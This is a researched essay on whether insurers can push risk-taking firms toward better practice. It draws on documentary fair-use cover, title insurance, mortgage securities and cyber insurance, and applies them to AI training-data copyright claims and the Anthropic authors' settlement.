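Producers can't choose to take the risk themselves. Aufderheide and Jaszi (2004), in *Untold Stories*, interviewed 45 documentary makers, mostly directors, about clearing rights. One of them, Jeffrey Tuchman, complained that broadcasters reject a film if the paperwork doesn't meet their lawyers' standards, even though the filmmaker has promised to cover the broadcasters' losses. Another, Jon Else, called the insurance the "chokepoint" of rights.

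### What clearance cost documentary makers

The interviews show how expensive these demands could become. Jonathan Caouette estimated that *Tarnation*, a film about his family, cost $218 in cash to make, but the final cost was $400,000, most of it for rights. Jack Walsh wanted about 15 seconds of *Dead Man Walking* for a programme about an opera based on the same book. Clearing the clip took weeks and about $8,500, and the team had to track down a dead actor's estate.

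Some filmmakers altered their footage. Else had filmed stagehands watching *The Simpsons*, and he replaced the picture on their television with footage he owned. Others paid for rights they did not need. PBS, the US public broadcaster, made Robert Stone clear films whose trailers he had used, which cost his company $25,000, although the trailers were in the public domain. Finished films could also become unavailable when licences expired. *Eyes on the Prize*, a landmark series on the civil rights movement, had five-year licences for much of its archive footage. By 2004 the licences had expired, the production company had closed, and nobody could broadcast or sell the series. Else put the cost of renewing the rights at $500,000.

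Films that nobody attempted are harder to count. Almost every filmmaker denied that copyright had stopped them from making a film. Aufderheide and Jaszi concluded that experienced filmmakers had learned not to consider projects that copyright might stop. Stone thought television had so many documentaries about the Second World War because the footage was in the public domain.

The researchers found their interviewees through business contacts and festival catalogues, so the study cannot show how common these losses were. It also cannot separate the insurers' influence from that of broadcasters, or from the prices that archives and music publishers charged, though all of these pushed filmmakers towards buying a licence.

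Gibson (2020), in *Rights Accretion Redux*, argues that cautious insurers, financiers and distributors make filmmakers pay a little now to avoid the risk of paying much more later, even where the law might not require a licence. *Accidental Rights*, an essay on the same theory, attributes a gradual widening of owners' rights to these decisions, because hardly anyone goes to court to find out whether a licence was necessary. An AI insurer that accepted only licences could have a similar effect by pushing developers to pay for training that a court might regard as fair use, as Judge Alsup did in Anthropic's case.

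### How insurers came to cover fair use

In November 2005, five filmmakers' organisations published the *Documentary Filmmakers' Statement of Best Practices in Fair Use*, working with Aufderheide's and Jaszi's centres at American University. It described when documentary makers considered it fair to quote material without permission. Courts deciding fair use cases may ask whether the user acted reasonably and in good faith by the standards of the field, so the statement could serve as evidence. Current's *Doc-makers get specific about copyright fair use* reported at the time that winning over the insurers would be crucial.

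*Fair Use Put to Good Use*, an article by Aufderheide for the International Documentary Association, describes how insurers came to cover fair use claims. In autumn 2006, Jaszi, Kozee and a television executive arranged meetings with insurers. Kozee then tried to insure *Hip Hop: Beyond Beats and Rhymes*, which quotes extensively from music and videos. Several companies were interested, and all of them wanted a lawyer's opinion on fair use. Jaszi supplied one, which the Statement made much easier to write, and AIG insured the film. Between January and May 2007, the four insurers that US documentary makers used most (AIG, MediaPro, ChubbPro and OneBeacon) announced that they would cover fair use claims.

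Most of them required the opinion letter. MediaPro also offered to pay filmmakers' legal costs if the defence failed, provided they had followed the Statement and either a Stanford University legal project had agreed to defend the film for free or certain Hollywood lawyers had agreed to do it for a reduced fee. It wanted a complete shot list too.

Insurers had therefore accepted a documented legal argument in place of a licence. They still required a record of the clips, because a lawyer cannot judge an unlisted clip. QBE's 2015 form asks documentary makers who rely on fair use for a letter stating that the lawyer has reviewed the final film and its use of clips. In the earlier table for Bartz's novel, such a letter would support the "licence or legal theory" line, but the other lines would still need filling in.

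The change was worth a lot to filmmakers. *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* used about 134 clips from major film companies under fair use, and the makers of *Wanderlust* saved $400,000 in licence fees. Aufderheide and Sinnreich (2015), in *Documentarians, Fair Use and Free Expression*, surveyed 489 documentary makers and found that fair use, exotic in 2004, had become common. Filmmakers who still altered work because of copyright had made that decision themselves. Aufderheide helped to create the Statement and so had an interest in its success, but QBE's form is independent evidence that fair use had become routine for insurers.

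Training data would be harder to insure in this way. Documentary makers usually quote short extracts, and the Statement notes that judges had generally sided with them in the few cases that reached court. An AI developer copies whole works, and its lawyers have only a few recent rulings to rely on, so an underwriter could reasonably accept an opinion letter for a documentary and refuse one for training data.

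### Land-title insurance

Someone buying a house in the United States may later discover an unpaid debt secured on it, or an heir who never agreed to an earlier sale. Before the purchase, title professionals search public land records for such problems and try to resolve them. The insurer then covers defects that the search missed, for a single premium. Most insurance covers future events, but a title policy covers past ones. Insurance for a training set that a developer had already collected would do the same.

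Searching the title to a single property takes a lot of work. More than 80% of home purchases require title professionals to review at least 11 documents, according to a trade survey in MBA Newslink's *Title Insurance Premium Volume Grows 14%*. A study cited in PR Newswire's *Nearly 30% of Title Insurers' Losses and Claims Expenses Arise* estimates that a standard transaction takes about 22 hours and a difficult one 45 hours. About 36% of transactions are difficult.

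Title insurers spend very little of their premiums on claims. In 2025 they earned an average of $1,367 per policy and incurred $53 of losses and claims costs, according to *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026) from the NAIC, the regulators' association. Their loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on claims and claims handling, was 4.4%, compared with about 66.5% for US property and casualty insurers as a whole. Title insurers' expenses came to 98.5% of premiums, compared with about 26% for the wider industry, but they stayed profitable through investments and other income. In the first quarter of 2026, the title industry collected $4.5 billion in premiums and paid nearly $151 million in claims (HousingWire's *Title insurance premiums rise to $4.5B in Q1* (2026)).

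These expenses cover selling as well as searching. Title agents, who do much of the work and also sell the policies, received 72.6% of the industry's operating expenses in 2025. In Texas, agents kept about $2.09 billion of the $2.50 billion in premiums in 2024, according to the Texas Department of Insurance. Industry data in National Mortgage Professional's *Inflation Impacts Title Insurance, But Coverage Cost Stays Low* suggest that about 70 cents of each dollar of revenue pays for staff and for acquiring and analysing land records, though that figure does not separate searching from selling. The low loss ratio fits the idea that good checking leaves little to insure, but it could also mean that customers pay too much.

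Even a careful search of public records cannot find fraud or forgery. Milliman's *2025 Analysis of Claims and Claims-Related Losses* (2025), which studied claims data from title insurers, found that these problems caused about 40% of claim costs on refinanced home loans. Fraud and forgery claims averaged about $207,000 each, nearly seven times as much as other claims. If someone forges a signature, the land register can show a normal transfer. Similarly, a dataset with a false licence label would pass a check of its labels.

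### Mortgage securities and the seller's word

Before the 2008 financial crisis, US banks bundled home loans into securities, and specialist insurers promised to pay investors if the borrowers didn't. One of them, Assured Guaranty, insured two securities that Flagstar Bank created in 2005 and 2006. They contained about $900 million of home equity loans, and Flagstar stated that the loans met its own lending guidelines, according to Orrick's *Assured Wins $90 Million in Damages in RMBS Breach of Contract Trial*. Flagstar had to fix or buy back any loan that materially broke its promises.

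Assured did some checking but relied on Flagstar's statements, and it sued after losses mounted. Its expert examined a sample of 800 loans and found 606 defective, with substantial fraud among them, according to Midpage's *Assured Guaranty Municipal Corp. v. Flagstar Bank* (2013). Flagstar argued that many of the defects were immaterial or fixable. In February 2013 the judge found that the loans "pervasively breached" Flagstar's promises and awarded Assured the full $90.1 million it sought. The Bond Buyer's *Landmark Legal Victory for Assured in RMBS Case* reported that this was the first such lawsuit decided at trial. Flagstar then settled for $105 million and agreed to reimburse future claims (HousingWire's *Assured Guaranty and Flagstar settle all RMBS claims*). DSNews reported that Assured had pursued Credit Suisse and UBS over similar allegations, and that another insurer, MBIA, was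 suing Flagstar and Countrywide.

This case gives mixed support to the idea, discussed earlier, that an insurer can accept an applicant's answers and investigate only after a claim. Assured got its money, but it won about seven years after the second security was issued, and the threat of a lawsuit had not stopped Flagstar from including bad loans. Its recovery also depended on Flagstar still being able to pay, which an insurer could not count on with a small AI company. An underwriter who had examined 800 loans in 2005 would probably have found many of the same defects, although some of the fraud may have been harder to spot before borrowers defaulted.

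Title insurers went through the same housing crash with much smaller losses. Their loss ratio was 5.0% for 2000 to 2004 and 12.8% for 2008 (Casualty Actuarial Society, 2009). Higher estimates of losses on policies sold in earlier years accounted for 5.5 percentage points of the 2008 figure. The comparison is not quite fair, because title insurers never guaranteed that borrowers would repay.

### When checking works

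Five conditions seem to matter, and mortgage securities met few of them.

| Condition | Feature film | House | Mortgage security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few items to check | Usually | Yes, one property | No, a large pool of loans |
| Identifiable owners or parties | Usually, except for some old works | Usually | Yes, but borrowers' details could be false |
| Searchable registers | Copyright records, with gaps | Public land records | Loan files in the seller's hands |
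| A buyer who insists on proof | Distributor | Usually the mortgage lender | Investors wanted the guarantee |
| Checking before cover begins | Yes | Yes | Partly, with reliance on the seller |

More items cost more to check and increase the possible loss. Macklem (2019), in *Errors and Omissions Insurance for Film and Media Productions*, describes productions ranging in risk from cooking shows to documentaries full of clips. Before legal costs, a $1 million limit would cover the ordinary maximum statutory award of $30,000 per work for only 33 works, and a training corpus can contain millions.

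Film insurers have found ways to partly make up for incomplete registers and unidentifiable owners. Copyright exists without registration, so a search of official records can miss an owner, and Aufderheide and Jaszi describe "orphan works" whose owners nobody can identify. Producers fill these gaps with contributors' warranties and, since 2007, with lawyers' opinions on fair use. An AI developer could use both if it knew which works it had copied.

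Problems are easier to fix when insurers find them early. QBE lets a producer promise to obtain missing permissions before the first showing, which is reasonable because an editor can still cut a scene. A house seller can likewise pay off a debt before the sale closes. Removing one book's influence from a finished model is much harder, so an insurer of AI developers would need to see the records before training began.

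The film industry has no obvious way to make filmmakers clear rights when no buyer insists on it. Jeff Krulik used scenes from Hollywood films in his documentary *Hitler's Hat* without getting the rights. He could not sell the film to a distributor in that form, but he still put it on a website and showed it at festivals. An AI developer that offers its model directly to the public is in much the same position, unless its business customers start asking for proof of insurance.

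## Did cyber insurance make companies more secure?

Cyber insurance is a closer precedent for AI developers than film or land-title cover, because most of its customers could stay in business without it. Insurers also started with very little loss data and had to judge precautions inside companies' computer systems, which outsiders cannot easily see. They eventually got many companies to adopt a few basic security measures, but only after heavy losses, and it is hard to show how much those measures helped.

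### Cheap policies and unchecked questionnaires

In 1997 Steve Haase led the creation of a policy for the risks of online trade, which AIG underwrote. Premiums started at $2,500 a year, according to a book summary by getAbstract, and companies certified by the National Computer Security Association got a 25% discount. AIG was already rewarding companies for verified precautions, much as in Shavell's theory.

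Lawsuits made the cyber insurance market grow. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to report breaches of personal information, and people who learned that their data had been exposed began to sue. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, cite a 2015 study in which the average breached firm spent $1.07 million on legal costs and only $170,000 on notifying victims. Insurers started to cover those legal costs and later added coverage for ransomware and other attacks.

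The US government hoped this market would improve security. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to make the market grow. The theory was close to Ben-Shahar and Logue's, with the added hope that insurers would revise their demands every year, much faster than a regulator could.

*Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, provides the best evidence of what insurers did instead. It draws on more than 100 policies that insurers had filed with US state regulators. The wording varied less than people often assumed. The first five policies analysed included every type of covered loss found in the sample, and the first 13 included every type of exclusion. Insurers' questionnaires covered organisation, technology, internal procedures and legal compliance, but included little about the security of a company's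 suppliers, a gap that would matter for repackaged training data.

Pricing varied much more. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Schneier's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017), many insurers charged a flat rate based on expected losses. Others adjusted it for the company's revenue or assets, its industry, and the policy's limit and retention. Only the more sophisticated insurers used the answers about security in setting premiums. A company could therefore complete a long questionnaire without its answers affecting its premium.

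Filed documents show an insurer's formula, but an underwriter may have had discretion to depart from it. Insurers in what US regulators call the surplus lines market, which covers unusual or large risks, generally do not file their rates, and they now write most US cyber cover.

Insurers usually did not check the answers either. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff describe pressure from brokers and clients to keep assessments light. An insurer that insisted on a technical inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor that only sent a form. Forms also miss a lot, since a company that encrypts its data badly can truthfully answer that it uses encryption.

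### Ransomware and the price shock

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The number of ransomware events rose to about two and a half times its early-2019 level by the end of 2019, and to nearly six times that level by the end of 2020, according to figures from the broker Aon in *Cyber* (2025), by Koch, McCullough and Tashima. The NAIC (2021) reported that the 20 largest groups of cyber insurers had an average loss ratio of 66.9% in 2020, up from 44.6% in 2019. The worst-hit group's ratio was 114.1%, so it lost more on claims than it earned in premiums.

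Insurers had barely reacted by then, and the average cost of a policy rose by only 0.38% in 2020. Larger increases came over the next 18 months. In the table, the loss ratios up to 2023 and the price changes are Aon's figures, taken from Koch and colleagues. The price changes compare what clients paid with what the same clients paid a year earlier. Premiums come from the NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) and *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). The latest figures come from Hinton (2026), *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*.

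| Year | Loss ratio | US premiums written | Price change, first quarter | Price change, fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 45% | $3.15bn | – | – |
| 2020 | 67% | $4.07bn | +3% | +12% |
| 2021 | 67% | $6.54bn | +27% | +123% |
| 2022 | 45% | $9.69bn | +116% | −1% |
| 2023 | 42% | $9.84bn | −19% | −10% |
| 2024 | 49% | $9.14bn | −8% | −5% |
| 2025 | 53% | $9.46bn | – | – |

A client that paid $100,000 in late 2019 and had the average change each year would have paid about $250,000 in late 2021 and still about $211,000 in late 2024. Some companies stopped buying coverage, and the number of US policies fell by 6.8% in 2021, although total premiums rose by 61%.

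According to the NAIC, insurers also raised deductibles and added sublimits, which cap what a policy pays for a particular kind of loss. Then they began to insist on specific precautions. The best known is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. MFA suited insurers because they could ask about it in a yes-or-no question and it addressed the use of stolen passwords, a common route into company networks.

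Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, blame competition for the delay. They argue that insurers competing for customers could not insist on good security, and that an earlier minimum standard might have spread MFA sooner and lessened the ransomware surge. Romanosky is a co-author, and other co-authors work for insurers and brokers. Nobody can test what would have happened under an earlier standard, but the timing fits their explanation, because insurers made their demands when they were losing money and had less reason to fear losing customers.

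Accounts differ on whether insurers should have seen the surge coming. Trout attributes the surge mainly to the pandemic, when staff suddenly began working from home on poorly protected systems. Schwarcz and Wolff see it as a sign of how little insurers knew about ransomware. Aon's data partly supports Schwarcz and Wolff, because ransomware was already growing quickly in 2019, before the pandemic.

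### The soft market of 2026

Cyber insurance prices have been falling for years, though brokers and rating agencies date the start differently. Clients of the broker Aon saw their first small decrease at the end of 2022, while Marsh, another broker, recorded the first US fall at the end of 2024. AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, counted the first quarter of 2026 as the eighth straight quarter of US price cuts (Hemenway, 2026, *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium*).

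Losses are rising at the same time. US insurers received 56,323 cyber claims in 2025, up 20%, and the loss ratio passed 50% for the first time since the ransomware surge. In Mixides's *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market* (2026), the analyst Christopher Graham notes that prices rose immediately during that surge but are now falling faster. S&P Global quoted a Marsh broker calling the British market in 2026 "a bit of a bloodbath", with average price cuts of 7% and cuts of 19% for companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion. Sellers reported in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (2026) that warnings about AI-assisted attacks had not reversed the trend by October.

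This may not last. Snape (2026), in *Cyber rates keep falling*, thought prices might be close to their floor. In one scenario in S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, continued underpricing ends in a correction like the one in 2021, with sharp price rises and tighter underwriting.

Buyers have used their stronger position to get higher limits and lower retentions, according to the NAIC, so companies now bear less of their own losses. Insurers may still have kept their security requirements, since AM Best still describes underwriting as cautious and the NAIC reports that companies have kept investing in controls. But a company that objects to an insurer's questions can probably find another insurer more easily now than in 2021.

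The structure of the market also limits what insurers can check. About 63% of US cyber policies in 2025 were small additions to other business policies, and they brought in only 3.9% of premiums. That is roughly $80 a year each, too little to pay for anyone to look at a customer's computers. Mixides reports that many large companies with sophisticated security have moved some or all of their cyber risk to captives, which are insurers they own. Outside insurers therefore have the least influence over the largest companies. Only an estimated 10% to 20% of small and midsize businesses buy cyber cover, according to Hinton.

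### Did the new controls reduce losses?

Higher prices, rather than MFA and the other controls, caused most of the fall in the loss ratio from 67% in 2021 to 45% in 2022. Aon's figures for US-based insurers show that premiums rose from $4.83 billion to $7.22 billion over the same period. Multiplying by the loss ratios gives losses of about $3.2 billion in both years. The estimate is rough, because insurers calculate the ratio on premiums earned during the year rather than premiums written, but it shows no sign of a large drop in losses.

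The following year is better evidence for the insurers. By Aon's count, ransomware events more than tripled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2023, but insured losses did not rise, at about $3.0 billion by the same calculation. Better backups and authentication could explain this. So could higher deductibles and sublimits, which leave part of the loss with the policyholder without preventing it. Aon's count also includes attacks on companies with no insurance, so the extra attacks may have fallen mostly on them.

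Timing is another problem. Aon found that claims per stand-alone cyber policy fell every year from 2020 to 2022, according to *US Cyber Insurers' Performance Improved in 2022 Amid Favorable Trends*, so the decline began before most of the price rises and new requirements. Losses grew because the average claim grew, by 66% in 2020 and 25% in 2021. That growth slowed to 7% in 2022, as one would expect if backups were helping companies recover without paying ransoms, but the new sublimits could also explain the slowdown.

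*Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), by the broker Marsh McLennan, compared clients' answers to hundreds of questionnaires with their claims. Companies that used automated tools to apply secure settings to their systems were about six times less likely to have an incident. But even companies that used multifactor authentication for all important data and all remote and administrator access were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack.

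These ratios are weak evidence of cause and effect. A company that configures its servers automatically probably also has a larger security budget and more experienced staff, and either could explain its lower rate of incidents. The clients also answered the questions themselves. If some companies say they use MFA everywhere but have missed a few accounts, the comparison will understate how well complete MFA works. Insurers often can't correct this from claims files because, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out, lawyers may prefer not to record which safeguards were in place.

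Coalition, a cyber insurer, scans its customers' internet-facing systems, so it doesn't have to rely on their answers. It reported that customers with a particular Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023. The device may not explain the whole difference, because companies that leave old equipment exposed may be careless in other ways too. A stronger test would need a change like Michigan's switch to private tank insurance, such as a security measure becoming compulsory for one group of companies but not for a similar group.

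### What Schwarcz and Wolff conclude about AI

Schwarcz, a law professor who co-wrote the earlier critique of regulation by insurance, and Wolff, a cybersecurity policy scholar, think the same thing will happen with AI safety. If governments make AI companies liable for more harm, the companies will buy insurance, and insurers will decide which precautions matter. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do this badly, for the same reasons as in cyber insurance. Data on past harms is scarce and quickly goes out of date. Insurers lack the expertise to assess a complex system, and competition discourages them from paying for it. They also don't know which safeguards work. A failure in one widely used model could affect many customers at once, so insurers will limit their cover.

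They argue that premiums would then be based on revenue and industry, and companies would learn that safety spending doesn't pay. They want regulators to require incident reports and audits directly. They regret that the US government did not pass a general law on reporting cyber incidents until 2022, after a decade of hoping that insurers would collect the data. They allow exceptions, such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are frequent and visible enough for insurers to model.

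Insurers covering training data would face only some of these problems. Copyright lawsuits are public, whereas companies can often keep breaches quiet, so insurers can learn what claims cost without relying on their customers to report them. Copyright owners also do not keep inventing ways around a developer's precautions, as criminals do. But the danger of many losses at once is at least as serious as in cyber insurance. If an appeal court ruled that training on whole books was not fair use, every developer that had relied on that defence could face claims, however carefully it had recorded its sources.

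The best reply to Schwarcz and Wolff is that insurers did spread a few precautions after suffering losses. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries with making MFA standard, though it dates this to the 2010s, earlier than Trout and colleagues do. The NAIC also links the tougher terms after the ransomware surge to better security practices among customers. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require MFA, encryption and firewalls, but object that insurers rarely verify how companies use them.

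Both sides can be right, because a company can adopt a control without using it everywhere. Pressure also came from outside the insurance industry. In May 2021 a US executive order told federal agencies to adopt MFA, and security advisers had recommended it for years. The threat of losing cover probably made many companies act sooner, but there is no good estimate of how many, or of how much harm this prevented.

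Some newer products rely less on questionnaires. Woods and Wolff (2024) include cyber warranties and partnerships with cloud providers in their history of the market. With a cyber warranty, a security vendor promises to pay if its own product fails. The NAIC explains that vendors can use data from their own tools to judge the risk, but the warranties are narrow and have strict conditions, and many have never paid out.

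### A false answer about authentication

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for a cyber policy in 2022. Its application included a signed statement that it required multi-factor authentication for email, remote access to the network, and administrators' access to servers and backups. Travelers issued a policy that began in April. In May criminals attacked ICS with ransomware, and ICS made a claim.

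Travelers investigated, and in July it filed a lawsuit alleging that ICS had used MFA only to protect its firewall. It asked the federal court to rescind the policy (treat it as though it had never existed), saying it would not have issued the policy on those terms if it had known the truth. In August ICS agreed to the rescission and the case ended, so no judge decided whether the statement was a lie or an honest misunderstanding.

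The threat of losing cover has a weakness as a way to enforce an insurer's demands. ICS gave an inaccurate answer to a specific question, even though a company officer signed it and the company risked losing its cover. Travelers discovered the problem within weeks of the attack, but ICS had already suffered the harm that MFA might have prevented. Lawyers and brokers discussed the case widely, which may have made other applicants more careful, but one lawsuit is not enough to measure that effect.

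Insurers can also refuse a claim without cancelling the policy. Some policies have what the NAIC calls a "failure to maintain security" exclusion, which removes cover if the customer's security falls below a minimum standard. It is hard to know how often insurers use such terms. In 2024 US insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without payment and 9,941 with payment, but many of the unpaid claims were probably smaller than the customer's retention, and others may have been precautionary reports.

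Rescission could hurt third parties in a training-data case. ICS was claiming for its own losses, so cancelling its policy mainly hurt the company that had given the wrong answer. If an insurer cancelled a small AI developer's liability policy because the developer had hidden its use of pirated books, the writers whose books it used might have to seek damages from a company that could not pay them.

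### NotPetya and the war exclusion

In June 2017, malicious software known as NotPetya spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software and scrambled data on computers around the world. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. Merck, the American drug company, lost the use of more than 40,000 computers and estimated its losses at about $1.4 billion.

Merck claimed on its property insurance, which totalled $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Its "all risks" policies covered any physical loss or damage they did not exclude, including damage to data and software. Several insurers refused to pay, citing an old exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents.

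A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. He found that the exclusion referred to traditional warfare, and that the insurers had not changed the wording even though they knew governments carried out cyberattacks. An appeals court agreed in May 2023. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, shortly before the state Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

Trout estimates that the attack cost insurers about $3 billion, and uses it to argue that insurers price serious cyber risks fairly well overall. Cyber insurers' loss ratio in 2017 was only 32.4%, and their prices stayed stable for the next two years. But Romanosky and colleagues put the entire US cyber market at around $2 billion of premiums a year at about that time. If most of a $3 billion loss had fallen on cyber policies, even across several countries, the loss ratio would probably have been higher. Much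 of the loss therefore seems to have fallen on other policies, such as Merck's. Trout adds that accurate pricing across the market is little evidence that insurers price individual customers accurately.

This was silent cover. Property underwriters had little reason to ask Merck how it updated its software or separated its networks, because they were thinking about fires and storms. When the claims came in, insurers mainly responded by rewriting policies. From 2020, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, required its underwriters to state clearly whether property policies covered cyber losses. From March 2023, it also required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude losses from certain state-backed attacks. The new wording made it clearer to customers what they had bought, but an exclusion does not require anyone to improve their security.

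### From authentication to provenance

If insurers treated training data the way they treated cyber risk, they would probably start with a few yes-or-no questions. They might ask whether a developer had ever downloaded a pirate library, whether it kept a list of its data sources, and whether a lawyer had reviewed the licences. The question about pirate libraries would be useful even if insurers didn't check the answer, since a developer could lose its cover for answering falsely. The question about data sources has the same weakness as the one ICS answered, because a developer with excellent records for its licensed archives and none for its web data might honestly tick "yes".

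Insurers' habit of waiting for losses before asking about a risk would do more damage with training data than with cyber security. A company that turns on MFA after a wave of attacks is better protected against the next one, but a developer that deletes pirated books from its library is still liable for having copied them. If insurers ask about training data several years late, their questions can improve only future training runs.

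Training data provenance is also harder to check than network security. The cyber insurer Coalition can find an exposed device by scanning the internet, but a training corpus sits on private servers, so an underwriter would have to ask for access. Customers resisted intrusive assessments even in cyber insurance, where the insurer only wanted to see their security settings.

An annual questionnaire also goes out of date between renewals. If Anthropic had applied for insurance in May 2021, a month before the LibGen download, it could truthfully have answered that it had never used LibGen, and the insurer would have had no reason to ask again until the following year.

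## Who has paid for training-data claims so far?

Cyber insurers asked harder questions after paying for a wave of attacks. No comparable insurance loss from training data is publicly known yet. The largest payment so far is the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay authors in 2025, and at least part of it was the company's own money. OpenAI has bought some insurance for AI risks, but the people who described it to the press agreed it falls far short of the claims against the company.

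### From the fair use ruling to a settlement

In June 2025 Judge Alsup excused Anthropic's training on books but not its library of pirated copies. He compared the training to a person reading a book and later using it to form new ideas, according to The Conference Board's *Judge Preliminarily Approves Settlement in Anthropic Copyright Case*. He left Anthropic's liability for the library to be decided at trial.

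Anthropic could have avoided that liability by buying the books, as the legal scholar Luke McDonagh points out in Fortune's *Anthropic settlement with authors may be the first domino to fall* (2025). Deven Desai, a professor at Georgia Tech, puts the average price of a book at about $20 in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025). At that price, one copy of each book in the settlement would have cost less than $10 million, and seven million books, roughly the number of pirated files, would have cost $140 million. Nobody knew in 2021, though, that a judge would treat bought books so differently from pirated ones.

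Alsup then allowed the three authors to bring a class action. The pirated collections held more than seven million files, so at the statutory maximum of $150,000 a work, damages could in theory have reached just over $1 trillion. Anthropic told the court that it felt "inordinate pressure" to settle. Its request for an appeals court to review the class decision was still pending when the two sides signed a term sheet in August 2025. The trial was due in December.

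### What the settlement covered

Alsup has since retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the final terms on July 20, 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) counts 482,460 works, which makes the average about $3,100 per work before costs. A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and its owner had registered the copyright within five years of publication. The owner also had to register before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. These rules left about one title for every 15 pirated files.

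Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror and any copies made from them, unless the law requires it to preserve them. It keeps its models. Some authors asked the judge to order a licensing scheme, the deletion of models, or credit for sources in Claude's answers, but she ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement.

Anthropic also stated that no part of either collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. Alsup had found in an earlier order that the company trained models on parts of LibGen. Both can be true if those models were never released commercially, but only Anthropic's own records of what each model was trained on could confirm that. An insurer covering a commercial model would want the same statement in the application, and the developer could lose its policy if the statement were false.

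The settlement leaves Anthropic with some legal risk. Authors gave up claims over past copying and training, but not claims over Claude's output or over Anthropic's conduct from August 25, 2025 onward. Owners of books missing from the list can still sue, although those who never registered their copyrights generally cannot get statutory damages. Owners of 1,802 listed works opted out in time. Damages for those works would total $270 million at the highest statutory award, but under $6 million at the settlement's rate.

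The list of works is a provenance record compiled after the fact. Lawyers could match the identifiers in the pirated libraries to copyright registrations. The administrator then gathered contact details from authors' groups, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and commercial databases, and sent notices to possible owners of 99.98% of the works. It expected to spend about $15 million, or about $31 a work. By April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3% of the list. Tracing the owners of half a million published books is therefore affordable, at least for registered books with standard identifiers and owners who expect to be paid about $3,000. Most web pages and photographs have no such identifiers.

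### How Anthropic has paid

The original schedule had four instalments and would have run until September 2027 (AI Law Wiki, *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*). The share sale brought the last instalment forward.

| Instalment | Original deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | October 2, 2025 | Paid under the original schedule |
| $300 million | After final approval | Followed the approval of July 2026 |
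| $450 million | September 25, 2026 | Paid on August 19, 2026, with interest |
| $450 million | September 25, 2027 | Fell due within 30 days of the November 2026 share sale |

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) describes the August payment, based on a report to the court by the authors' lawyers. Under the settlement, the final instalment is due early if Anthropic completes a "qualifying funding event". Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the company's $81.3 billion share sale met that condition.

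The first three instalments of the Bartz v. Anthropic settlement add up to 70% of the total, so the settlement site described the first payment to authors as about 70% of each award. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this payment went out in the week of November 23 and was $2,203.56 a work for nearly 450,000 works, which implies a total of about $3,150 a work. The total stays above $3,000 after legal fees because owners who filed claims share the unclaimed money, and because the judge cut the lawyers' fees to $101.6 million from the $187.5 million they wanted.

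### What Anthropic told investors about insurance

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that, according to the filing, Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for the settlement. This suggests that insurers paid something, as does a report a year earlier by Dey, a Reuters journalist summarising the Financial Times, that Anthropic was partly using its own funds. Neither account gives the insurers' share.

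Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that one insurer, or the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports. This is weaker evidence about training data than the statement about the settlement, which describes something that has already happened. The warning concerns incidents such as the misuse of dangerous models, and companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue later.

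Sellers adds that the prospectus refers to the rising cost of directors' and officers' insurance. This insurance may end up covering training-data losses indirectly. Policies often exclude intellectual property disputes, and Abrams (2025), head of claims at the insurer Baleen Specialty, asks whether the Anthropic case could lead to claims against company directors instead. Shareholders might allege, for example, that directors let staff build a pirated library and so exposed the company to a huge settlement. Anthropic now has public shareholders who could bring such a case. If insurers do pay in this way, it will be under a kind of policy whose underwriters, Baker and Griffith found, did almost no monitoring of clients' conduct.

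### OpenAI's disputed limit

OpenAI's insurance limit for emerging AI risks is up to $300 million by one account, but Dey reports that another person said it was much lower. The people who described the limit to the Financial Times were anonymous, and later accounts such as EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) rely on the same article. The best estimate is therefore at most $300 million, with no known minimum.

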